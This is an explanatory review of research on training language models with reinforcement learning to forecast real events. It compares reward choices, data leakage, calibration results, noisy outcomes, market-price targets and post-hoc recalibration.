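For forecasting, larger steps aren't obviously desirable on questions where the rewards hardly differ. If the rollouts' forecasts differ by only a percentage point or two, the differences may be little more than noise. Yet dividing by the rewards' small standard deviation makes the advantages as large as in a group whose forecasts range from 20% to 90%.

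A compromise is to divide by a single standard deviation for the whole batch of questions. This controls the overall size of the updates without treating "yes" and "no" outcomes differently, so in a large batch it should leave the target almost unchanged. Ge and colleagues tried it on mathematics, where it did worse with the small model than the usual division did. None of these experiments measured its effect on calibration. Until someone does, subtracting the mean without dividing is the safer choice for training on uncertain outcomes, as in *AlphaBet* and other recent forecasting projects.

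## What happened when models were trained on the outcomes of real events?

Training on real outcomes has generally improved language models' calibration, most of all for models that started out badly calibrated. The models usually also got better at predicting which events would happen. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from the models learning that most forecasting questions resolve as "no".

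### The common recipe

A model learns nothing after its training ends, so an event from the following month is in its future even when everyone else knows the outcome. Researchers can therefore train a model to forecast without waiting for anything to happen. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect questions that settled after the model's knowledge cutoff.
2. Add news from before a chosen forecast date to the prompt.
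3. Sample several responses, each ending in a stated probability.
4. Score each probability against the outcome, usually with the negative Brier score, and update the model with GRPO or a similar algorithm, leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and scheduled close, and gave the model headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles, because markets don't have enough questions for large-scale training.

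Most later projects rely on such generated questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generates each question using only articles published before the forecast date, and a separate model looks up the outcome in later news. This avoids the bias of starting from articles about things that happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to compare five rewards. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) prefer open questions, such as who will be Ukraine's next prime minister. Their model, OpenForecaster, gives a name and its confidence in that answer.

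The forecasting start-up Mantic describes a more elaborate version in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Research agents prepare a file on each question before training begins. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, and a program calculates the chance that it happens before the deadline.

In other projects, the model does its own research during training. *AlphaBet* gives it a searchable archive of dated news. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets it search the live web to forecast events that are still open, so it can't have seen the outcomes in advance. Each evening the model forecasts up to 500 events due the next day. A day later, a program collects the outcomes and uses them to update the model.

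| Study | Model trained | Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 110,000 | Brier | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Log | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Log | 500 generated | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
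| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | gpt-oss-120b | 7,076 | Brier (one of five) | 965 generated | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 54,000 | Correctness + RLCR | 302 generated | Improved (charts) | Improved (charts) |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Brier | Metaculus, spring 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | Brier | 230 events | 0.731 → 0.626 (0-to-2 scale) | Not given |
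| Han and colleagues | Three models, 3–8B | Up to 500 a day for 8 days | Brier | 500 generated | Improved (charts) | Improved (charts) |

The rows don't show which methods work better, because the models, questions and available news differ from row to row. For a related reason, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* avoids building leaderboards across papers, citing an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found large gaps in what those papers disclosed.

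### Leaks in the training data

Leakage can spoil training as well as testing, because a model trained on questions that reveal their answers learns to look for giveaways. To train OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues had one model write up to three questions about each of 248,000 news articles. A second model checked the questions and kept the best. Over 40% of those it kept contained the answer, so it rewrote them, and a filter removed any that still revealed it. After further filtering, about 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

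The team then trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved them, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them further. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, presents this as its main lesson.

The test dates also matter, because a model's training data can reveal the outcomes it is tested on. Turtel and colleagues tested their model only on forecasts made after the last training question had settled. Mantic trained on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 but tested on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025, so some of the news in the training prompts may reveal the answers to test questions. Mantic's post mentions no safeguard against this. *Future-as-Label* tests Qwen3 on forecasts from February 2025 onwards,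 although the model came out in April 2025 and has no official knowledge cutoff. Chandak and colleagues started their test in May for that reason.

Researchers also disagree about whether to reuse questions. Turtel and colleagues trained on each question once, in date order, because repeating them led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues went through their questions five times and found no notable difference between date order and random order. Perhaps the risk of overfitting depends on the type of question, but nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

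### Calibration on Polymarket

The published version of the Polymarket study gives these results for the same 1,265 questions. The ReMax algorithm, like PPO, subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
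| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get an ECE of about 0.03 on a test of this size, so the market's 0.043 is only slightly above what chance alone would produce. The 95% interval for ReMax, 0.041 to 0.082, includes the figures for both GRPO and the market, so the test can't show which of the three is best calibrated. The figures for the untrained model and o1 fall outside the interval, so training probably did improve calibration. The interval should be wider if many of the questions are related, for example if several cover different temperature ranges for the same city and day.

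The differences in accuracy are clearer. Both trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one, but much worse scores than the market.

Turtel and colleagues also saw the overconfidence that dividing by the standard deviation can cause. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Some events are nearly certain, so extreme forecasts can be right, but many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000.

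Dropping the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or trail off into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. In a version trained on the larger dataset with these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were in the two extreme ranges and gibberish was rarer.

The forecasts may contain some information that market prices don't reflect. In a simulation, the researchers bet one share on every question, for the event if the model's forecast was above the market price and against it if the forecast was below. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. But o1 made $39 and even the untrained model made a profit, so some of the prices may have been out of date.

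### Which reward works best?

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* is the best-controlled comparison. It trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b five times with the same questions and settings, using a different strictly proper reward each time.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
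| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector, √(p² + (1 − p)²). Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to low decision thresholds and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 50%.

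Noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03 on 965 questions, so the four rewards with ECEs between 0.043 and 0.057 are hard to separate, especially with one training run each in the main comparison. Beta(8,8) is clearly worse. Its formula gives a threshold of 10% about 1/1,300 of the weight it gives to 50%, so a model's reward barely improves when it learns to distinguish 5% from 15%. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so most forecasts belong at low probabilities, where the incentive to be honest is too weak to be of much use.

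Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggests this is because the Brier score is bounded. But the log score did well in this comparison and in *Future-as-Label*. Both limit the model's probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst log reward for a valid forecast is −6.9, which may be enough to keep training stable.

For open questions, the reward also has to encourage the model to look for the right answer. Chandak and colleagues compared training on correctness alone, on the RLCR reward, and on the RLCR reward plus an extra point for a correct answer. They measured the results with the RLCR reward itself, which they call the Brier score. It runs from −1 to 1, higher is better, and an answer given 0% confidence always scores 0. Subtracting it from 1 gives the ordinary multi-outcome Brier score, if all the other possible answers count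 as having 0%.

Rewarding only correctness produced a negative score, worse than always stating 0% confidence. With RLCR alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This fits the weak reward that RLCR gives for unlikely guesses. Adding the extra point for correctness reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4% and raised accuracy on the validation questions, with about the same score as RLCR alone.

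### Does the calibration carry over?

*Future-as-Label* trained its model only on generated questions, but the model's ECE also halved on questions that people had written for Metaculus. After training, ECE was 0.104 on 293 Metaculus questions, where the noise level is roughly 0.06, and 0.060 on 500 new generated questions, where the noise level is roughly 0.04. The model therefore still had a noticeable calibration error on the Metaculus questions.

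The format of the training questions makes more difference. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open questions, on 20,000 yes/no questions, or on 10,000 of each. Training on open questions raised its score on other open questions from −0.009 to 0.086, but didn't improve its forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes/no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but raised the score on open questions only to 0.004. The mixture helped with both, so the team added 2,000 Metaculus questions when training the final model.

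The finished OpenForecaster beat gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, on the combined score for 302 open questions from May to August 2025. But gpt-oss-120b did much better on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge). The model was right on only about a fifth of the open forecasting questions before training, so the training probably taught it to state lower confidence in general, which may explain the improvement. Lower confidence would improve calibration on any test where a model is overconfident, even if it got no better at recognising which of its answers were wrong.

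### Training a model to find evidence

In *AlphaBet*, the model searches an archive, opens articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. It forecasts each training event on several dates, and each forecast gets its own reward. On later events, training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (on the 0-to-2 scale) and raised the share of events on which its top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. The trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools. On FutureX, a separate benchmark, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. It was still much worse than the Polymarket crowd. Its average log score was 0.40 lower than the crowd's, compared with 0.73 lower before training.

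The researchers tested whether the model had become better at searching or at forecasting from what it found. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had collected for each question, then had several models forecast from each set without tools. The table shows Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
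| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every forecaster did better with the articles the trained model found, so training improved the search. But using those articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, while replacing the untrained forecaster with the trained one improved it by about 0.06.

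Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than the 0.771 it would have got by spreading its probability evenly over the possible outcomes, so it must have been making distinctions without a good basis. The trained model scored 0.765, about the same as an even spread. Over half of its advantage as a forecaster therefore remains without articles, and much of that looks like a correction of overconfidence. The rest of the advantage may come from interpreting the articles better.

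Forecasting each event on several dates also helped. A version trained on one date per event, with the same number of rollouts per update, scored 0.668. The benefit of several dates was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the event and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model keep notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because it got no reward for notes that were useful later.

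*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a Qwen model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time on about 2,100 questions. Its ECE fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when it was given the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither search nor a price. Noise alone would give an ECE of about 0.06 on the 265 test questions, so 0.065 is close to the best result the test could detect. The model also went from 3.8 searches per forecast to 2.25, because training made it less likely to search again after poor results.

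Han and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy generally improved in all three of their models over eight days of live training. But the models could look up prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to find and copy prices. The program also discarded the roughly 36% of questions whose outcomes weren't available by the next evening. If many of those were about postponed or cancelled events, too many of the remaining questions would be about events that did happen.

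The paper calls its algorithm GRPO and doesn't mention removing the standard-deviation division. If the team kept it, the falling ECE seems to conflict with the evidence that the division causes overconfidence. But the team trained each model on only around 2,600 settled questions, which may have been too few for the distortion to build up.

### A method that failed to carry over

*AlphaBet* also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, using newly generated questions. The training improved the Brier score on FutureX from 0.612 to 0.583. On Forecast-Dojo, the main set of test events, it worsened the score from 0.731 to 0.765, although the model's top choice was right slightly more often.

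*AlphaBet* attributes this to OpenForecaster's method, which trains on articles chosen in advance, so the model never practises searching. When they had to do their own searching, the trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast and the untrained model made 12.4.

The scoring probably contributed as well. OpenForecaster gives one answer and a confidence, but the test needs a probability for every outcome, so the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. For example, an event might have eight possible outcomes, about the average for this test, with true chances of 50%, 35% and 2.5% for each of the other six. A forecaster who reports all eight true chances expects a Brier score of 0.62. One who reports only the favourite, at 50%, is assigned about 7% for each of the others and expects a worse score of 0.71. This 0.09 difference is much larger than the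 0.034 by which the trained model fell behind, so the result is weak evidence that the training harmed its calibration. It does show that one answer with a confidence is a poor substitute for a full forecast when several outcomes have a serious chance.

### How much of the gain is calibration?

Most of these studies report ECE but not the reliability part of the Brier score. If the gap between forecast and frequency were equally large in every bin, reliability would equal ECE squared. The change in squared ECE therefore gives a rough estimate of how much of each improvement in Brier score came from calibration.

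| Model and test | Fall in Brier score | Fall in ECE² | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, ReMax, Polymarket | 0.025 | 0.004 | 16% |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.068 | 0.036 | 54% |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated questions | 0.045 | 0.026 | 58% |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Brier reward | 0.021 | 0.009 | 42% |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, log reward | 0.021 | 0.010 | 49% |

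These shares are probably too low. Reliability is larger than ECE² when the gaps are uneven, and it was twice as large in the earlier worked example. If the same ratio held here, calibration might account for about a third of the gain on Polymarket and nearly all of it in *Future-as-Label*. The untrained Qwen3-32B was so badly calibrated that its Brier score on Metaculus, 0.247, was barely better than always answering 50%, so it had much more to gain from better calibration.

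OpenForecaster's score equals accuracy minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open questions raised its accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and its score by 0.095, so the penalty must have fallen from 0.202 to 0.138, which accounts for two thirds of the gain. Before training, the model would have had a smaller penalty, 0.156, if it had stated 19% confidence in every answer. After training, its confidences did better than any constant figure would have, so they had become informative as well as lower.

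Mantic's figures can't be split this way. The post uses a version of the log score in which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested. The probability it typically gave to what happened rose from about 65% to 69%. Without the prepared research and the forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. This suggests that the model learned to use the research better and didn't just correct its general level of confidence.

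A model can achieve a real fall in calibration error by learning that questions of a certain type usually settle as "no", without getting better at judging how uncertain a particular event is. This could have happened in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, where 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. The improvement on Metaculus questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions usually settle as "no" too. In one tournament that Mantic cites, only 18.8% settled as "yes".

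OpenForecaster's consistency checks give some reason to suspect that the model learned to lean towards "no". Chandak and colleagues ran the ten checks designed by Paleka and colleagues on questions that settle by 2028. The paper's main text reports that violations fell by 44% on the betting-profit measure, but its detailed table shows an average fall of 15%. Most checks improved, including, slightly, the conditional check, which had tracked forecasting skill best in the earlier tests. The negation check got 46% worse. A model that leans towards "no" would do badly on that check because it would give too little probability both to an event and to its opposite, though other faults could have the same effect. A direct test would be to reword half of the test questions in the negative, so that their usual answer becomes "yes", and see whether the model is still well calibrated.

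## What does learning from a single noisy outcome do to forecasts and reasoning?

A strictly proper score favours the honest probability on average, but each real event has only one outcome. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier penalty 0.01 lower than a forecast of 60%. The actual penalty is 0.07 lower if the event happens and 0.13 higher if it doesn't.

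- If the event happens, 70% costs 0.09 and 60% costs 0.16, so the honest forecast is ahead by 0.07.
- If it doesn't, 70% costs 0.49 and 60% costs 0.36, so the honest forecast is behind by 0.13.

The difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092, about nine times its average. Over n independent events, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092/√n. For the expected gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, one needs

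n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

comparable events. With 100, the 60% forecaster still gets the better score about 12% of the time. If the dishonest forecast is only five points off, the number rises to about 1,340.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), an Oxford thesis, makes a similar point with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets the maximum reward. A forecast of 1/6 never does, whatever the roll.

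But a model can learn from thousands of unrelated events that its 90% forecasts are generally too high, because all its forecasts come from the same parameters. It therefore doesn't need 340 copies of every question. That probably explains why modest datasets, such as the roughly 2,100 questions in *Do Your Own Research*, have been enough to improve calibration. Lessons that apply only to a rare type of event are much harder to learn this way.

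### How luck gets into the reasoning

Suppose two rollouts forecast an event that has a 70% chance of happening. One reaches 70% by weighing the evidence properly, and the other reaches 95% because it misreads an article. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.0025, so the update favours the second rollout, including its misreading. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.90, and the update favours the first. The first rollout's penalty is 0.0625 lower on average, but the update favours the second 70% of the time.

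The blog post *OpenForecaster*, about Chandak and colleagues' model, says a drawback of yes/no questions is that a model can guess correctly for a bad reason, which training then reinforces. A question such as who will be a country's next prime minister is harder to answer correctly by luck.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, similarly warn that forecasting rewards are too easy to earn without proper reasoning. They suggest extra rewards for consistent reasoning or answering related questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a subtler danger it calls outcome-rationalizing reasoning. After a surprising election, for example, training might reinforce the rollouts that dismissed the polls, even if the polls were the best evidence available at the time. The survey presents this as a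 possible mechanism and doesn't measure how often it happens.

A model that trains on the same questions more than once can also memorise their outcomes if it recognises the questions. On a set of 70% events, this would cut its average training penalty from 0.21 to 0, which is 21 times the gain from correcting 60% to 70%. If the model then said "100%" about similar new events, its average penalty would be 0.30. The Polymarket project avoided this by using each question once. OpenForecaster improved despite five passes, so a few repetitions aren't always harmful.

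Lee and colleagues warn that forecasts can approach 0% or 100% after enough passes over the training data, and they suggest stopping training early. They cite the Polymarket project, where extreme forecasts appeared under standard GRPO. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may explain those forecasts better than repetition does.

Outcome noise alone doesn't push forecasts towards the extremes. When a forecast matches the event's true probability, the upward and downward pushes from the Brier score balance on average, so a single pass through the training data moves the forecast up and down with no consistent direction. A steady drift towards 0% or 100% requires another problem, such as memorised outcomes or a biased update.

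### Levy's simulated chance events

Levy tested how much a model can learn from chance outcomes when the right probabilities are known. The experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct number. In another, the correct number served as a percentage chance, so if it was 60, the program drew "100" with a probability of 60% and "0" otherwise, and scored the model's answer against the draw. A third version rewarded only the format of the answer.

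| Training target | Correct answers after 512 examples |
|---|---|
| The correct number | 75% |
| One random draw of 0 or 100 | about 65% |
| None (format only) | about 67.5% |

The model learned nothing useful from the random draws. Levy concludes that they were usually harmful, but this is less certain, because their results had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. That is as large as the amount by which they fell short of the format-only version.

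The thesis also used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. If the correct answer is 60 and the model's answers cluster around it, the formula from the earlier section gives a distorted target of about 69. Training may therefore have penalized correct answers for a reason unrelated to noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

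In a second experiment, Levy trained models on resolved questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes. This seems plausible for small models that start out overconfident, since moving every forecast to 50% can bring a large and reliable improvement, while learning which events are more likely takes much more data. But the Wikipedia tool was difficult to use, and the thesis doesn't repeat the experiment with a less noisy target, so other explanations are possible.

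These experiments bear on whether forecasting is a "verifiable" task like mathematics or coding, where a program can check an answer. Levy puts it in a grey zone, because there may be no correct answer when the model makes its forecast, but there will be one later. A program can then check the outcome and compute the score, such as a penalty of 0.09 for a forecast of 70% if the event happened. It can't check whether 70% was the right probability, except in artificial cases such as dice.

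### Replacing the outcome with a win rate

Singh and colleagues removed most of the outcome noise in a task well suited to doing so. Their 7-billion-parameter model forecasts the winners of American football games in the NFL while they are in progress. They first rewarded its forecasts according to the actual outcome. They report that this failed because a single outcome is a noisy target and because the updates corrupted the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its forecast.

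All forecasts made during a game are judged against the same final result, so if an underdog wins by a lucky bounce in the last minute, every earlier forecast of its defeat looks worse.

To address this, the researchers replaced the outcome with an empirical win rate, estimated from past games in a similar state. The 2017 paper on *iWinRNFL*, a statistical model of NFL games, explains that if a team has a 70% chance of winning from some point, and the game were played on from there 1,000 times, the team should win about 700 times. Nobody can replay a game, but one can use the results of other games with a similar score, time remaining and field position.

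For example, if teams won 280 of 400 independent games from similar states, the target is 70%. If the true chance is 70%, this estimate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, whereas a single outcome has a standard deviation of 46 points. Averaging the 400 games removes most of the luck from the target, so the model no longer needs hundreds of updates to average it out.

Singh and colleagues also used two methods to keep the update from directly reinforcing the reasoning. In one, the model gave its forecast without reasoning first. In the other, a gradient mask left the reasoning tokens out of the update, so the reward acted only on the forecast. With the mask, the reasoning may still shift a little, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the forecast, but the update doesn't directly reinforce an argument that led to a lucky forecast.

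With the new reward, the model that forecast directly became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model not trained for the task. Ordinary training with a chain of thought corrupted the model's reasoning, but with masking, the forecast still followed from the reasoning. However, a mask also prevents the reward from directly teaching the model to reason better.

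The trained model and the frontier model had the same Brier score, so neither was more accurate overall. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well forecasts separate winners from losers, so the frontier model, which was worse calibrated, must have separated them slightly better. A simple table of estimates also had the same score, which isn't surprising because the reward taught the trained model to reproduce what such a table contains. The market did slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the others didn't have.

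The study is good evidence that a less noisy target can repair calibration, but it doesn't show that a language model adds anything to a table of past results. Singh and colleagues' claim that training on outcomes degrades calibration in practice also looks too strong. Turtel and colleagues compared five proper rewards using single outcomes and no win rates, and all five lowered the calibration error.

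### Most events have no such record

Lee and colleagues note that the noise of individual outcomes is harder to overcome when there are few comparable events, which they call the sparsity problem. The NFL plays hundreds of games a year under nearly the same rules, but the United States elects a president every four years, so 340 comparable elections would take 1,360 years. Including elections from other countries would add data, but a president's chance of re-election in France may be a poor guide to the chance in the United States.

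Even where records exist, someone has to decide which past cases are similar enough to use. If the true chance is 70%, the win rate in 25 closely matched cases has a standard error of about 9 points. Using 2,500 loosely matched cases reduces the standard error to about 1 point, but if their average chance is 60%, the win rate will be about ten points too low, and adding more such cases would not correct it. A model trained to predict that win rate would learn to ignore whatever makes the present case unusual.

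Some scientific questions have a suitable record of past outcomes. For example, thousands of clinical trials have either finished or stopped early, so completion rates by disease and sponsor could serve as targets. There is no comparable record for whether a particular laboratory will be the first to achieve something.

### Market prices as targets

Many events with no close precedent have a market price, which gives a probability between 0 and 1 rather than a yes-or-no outcome. These prices can also be quite accurate. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.027 for prediction-market prices on 1,136 basketball games, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get from chance alone on that many games. Prices for obscure political questions with few traders may be much less accurate.

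Levy gave Qwen2.5 models short news summaries and trained them on the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions. The reward was the expected log score of the model's forecast, treating the market price as the true probability. Average scores for the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters rose from between −1.66 and −0.98 to between −0.42 and −0.31. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62 with the same summaries.

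This shows that small models can quickly learn to predict prices. It doesn't show that they became better than Claude at predicting events, because the test measured agreement with the market and only the Qwen models had been trained for that. The summaries also limited what the models could learn. One summary was wrong about what happened after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, and a trained model gave a 100% chance that the ceasefire had broken by the deadline, compared with the market's 0.6%. When Levy provided longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the trained models.

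Lee and colleagues compare prices and outcomes using an imaginary set of similar events. With only one event, the price is likely to be much closer to the true probability than the outcome is. As the number grows, the luck in the outcomes averages out, while errors in the prices may not. Suppose prices for a group of 70% events are all five points too low. The average outcome has a smaller expected squared error than the price once there are more than

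0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84

events. If the prices are only two points off, it takes 525.

They also suggest using a later price as the target, and illustrate this with a SpaceX launch. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an initial test succeeds. If it does, the launch has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, 40%. The chance of success before the test is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

An accurate market will move to 90% or 40% after the test. Either price is a noisy target for a forecast made before the test, but it is less noisy than the final outcome. With these prices as targets, distinguishing a 70% forecast from a 60% one takes about 96 events instead of 340. A later price can also provide a target for questions that are still open. Where there is no market, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast, though its mistakes then become part of the target.

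The table compares the possible targets for a 70% event, if the market price on the forecast date is 65%.

| Target | Average value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 70% | 46 points |
| Price on the forecast date | 65% | 0 |
| Average of outcome and price | 67.5% | 23 points |
| Price after the test, if accurate | 70% | 24 points |
| Win rate from 400 past cases | Depends on the cases | About 2 points |

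Averaging the outcome and the market price halves both the price's error and the outcome's standard deviation. Lee and colleagues describe a related compromise, from 2024 work by Halawi and colleagues, that accepts any forecast from the market price to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct.

A model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market, and may do poorly on questions that have no market. Levy's later blog post, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, reports that training on prices brought fast improvement on heavily traded questions but carried over poorly to others. Levy suggests this is because people write a lot about heavily traded questions online, so the model learns to look for someone else's forecast. Levy has since switched to real outcomes, with a larger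 model and better search tools, and reports large improvements. Levy compares the noise in outcomes to typos in pretraining text, which sometimes penalize a model for a good prediction of the next word. These errors average out if the updates gradually get smaller.

The post's results come from only 100 Metaculus questions, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not small differences in calibration. The model, tools and questions changed along with the target, so the results also don't show how much the change of target contributed. The best current evidence favours training on outcomes when there are thousands of questions, and on prices or a mixture of the two when there are few. Nobody seems to have compared outcomes with prices using the same model, questions and search tools, and without the division by the standard deviation.

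### More questions, more dates or larger batches

Training on more questions reduces noise without copying anyone's opinion, but only if the questions are about separate events. Ten thousand questions written from one month's news may depend on a few wars, elections and interest rate decisions. Lee and colleagues add that questions have to come from the short period after a model's knowledge cutoff. A model trained on economic indicators during a boom may therefore learn forecasts that fail in a recession.

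Asking about quantities or dates could extract more information from each event. Levy's post suggests asking when a company will release a product instead of whether it will do so by June. A release in July and one in the following year would both count as "no" on the yes-or-no question, but they would give the model different feedback on the date question.

Forecasting each event on several dates, as *AlphaBet* does, adds training examples but not outcomes. Five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent forecasts, by the earlier formula for related questions. The gain that *AlphaBet* found may come largely from practice at forecasting with different amounts of evidence.

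A forecasting agent can also learn from a question before its outcome is known. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes an agent, Milkyway, that returns to the same open question as news arrives. It compares its new forecast and evidence with the old ones to find what it missed, and saves the lessons in external notes. Milkyway doesn't have to wait for a noisy outcome, but its later forecast can be wrong too, and it might then learn to repeat its own mistake.

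Larger batches reduce noise by averaging the outcomes of more questions before each update. Using four times as many independent questions per batch halves the noise, but a single pass through the data then has only a quarter as many updates. Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't have the same benefit, because they all share one outcome. Levy advises against very large groups of rollouts, because one will nearly always give 0% and another 100%, and one of those two will get the best reward. Levy reports that this is a serious problem mainly for small models, since larger ones more often give reasonable forecasts in all their rollouts.

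## Can a model's probabilities be corrected without retraining it?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can adjust its probabilities afterwards. If a model's 90% forecasts have come true 75% of the time, they can treat its next 90% forecast as 75%. Recalibration does this for all probabilities by fitting a curve from stated probability to observed frequency on questions whose outcomes are known, then applying the curve to new forecasts.

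The simplest useful curve has one parameter:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the log-odds by a raises the odds to the power a.

- With a = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become √9 = 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%. Values of a below 1 correct overconfidence.
- With a = 1.5, the odds for 70% go from 2.33 to 2.33^1.5 = 3.56, so 70% becomes 78%. Values above 1 correct underconfidence.

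This curve always leaves 50% where it is, so it can't correct a model that leans towards "yes" or "no". Platt scaling, which John Platt described in 1999, adds a shift:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Some papers also use the name for the version without b. In the earlier example, the model's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time and its 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time. A one-parameter curve that turns 90% into 70% also turns 30% into 42%. With a = 0.56 and b = −0.38, the two-parameter curve turns 90% into 70% and leaves 30% unchanged, which lowers the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21.

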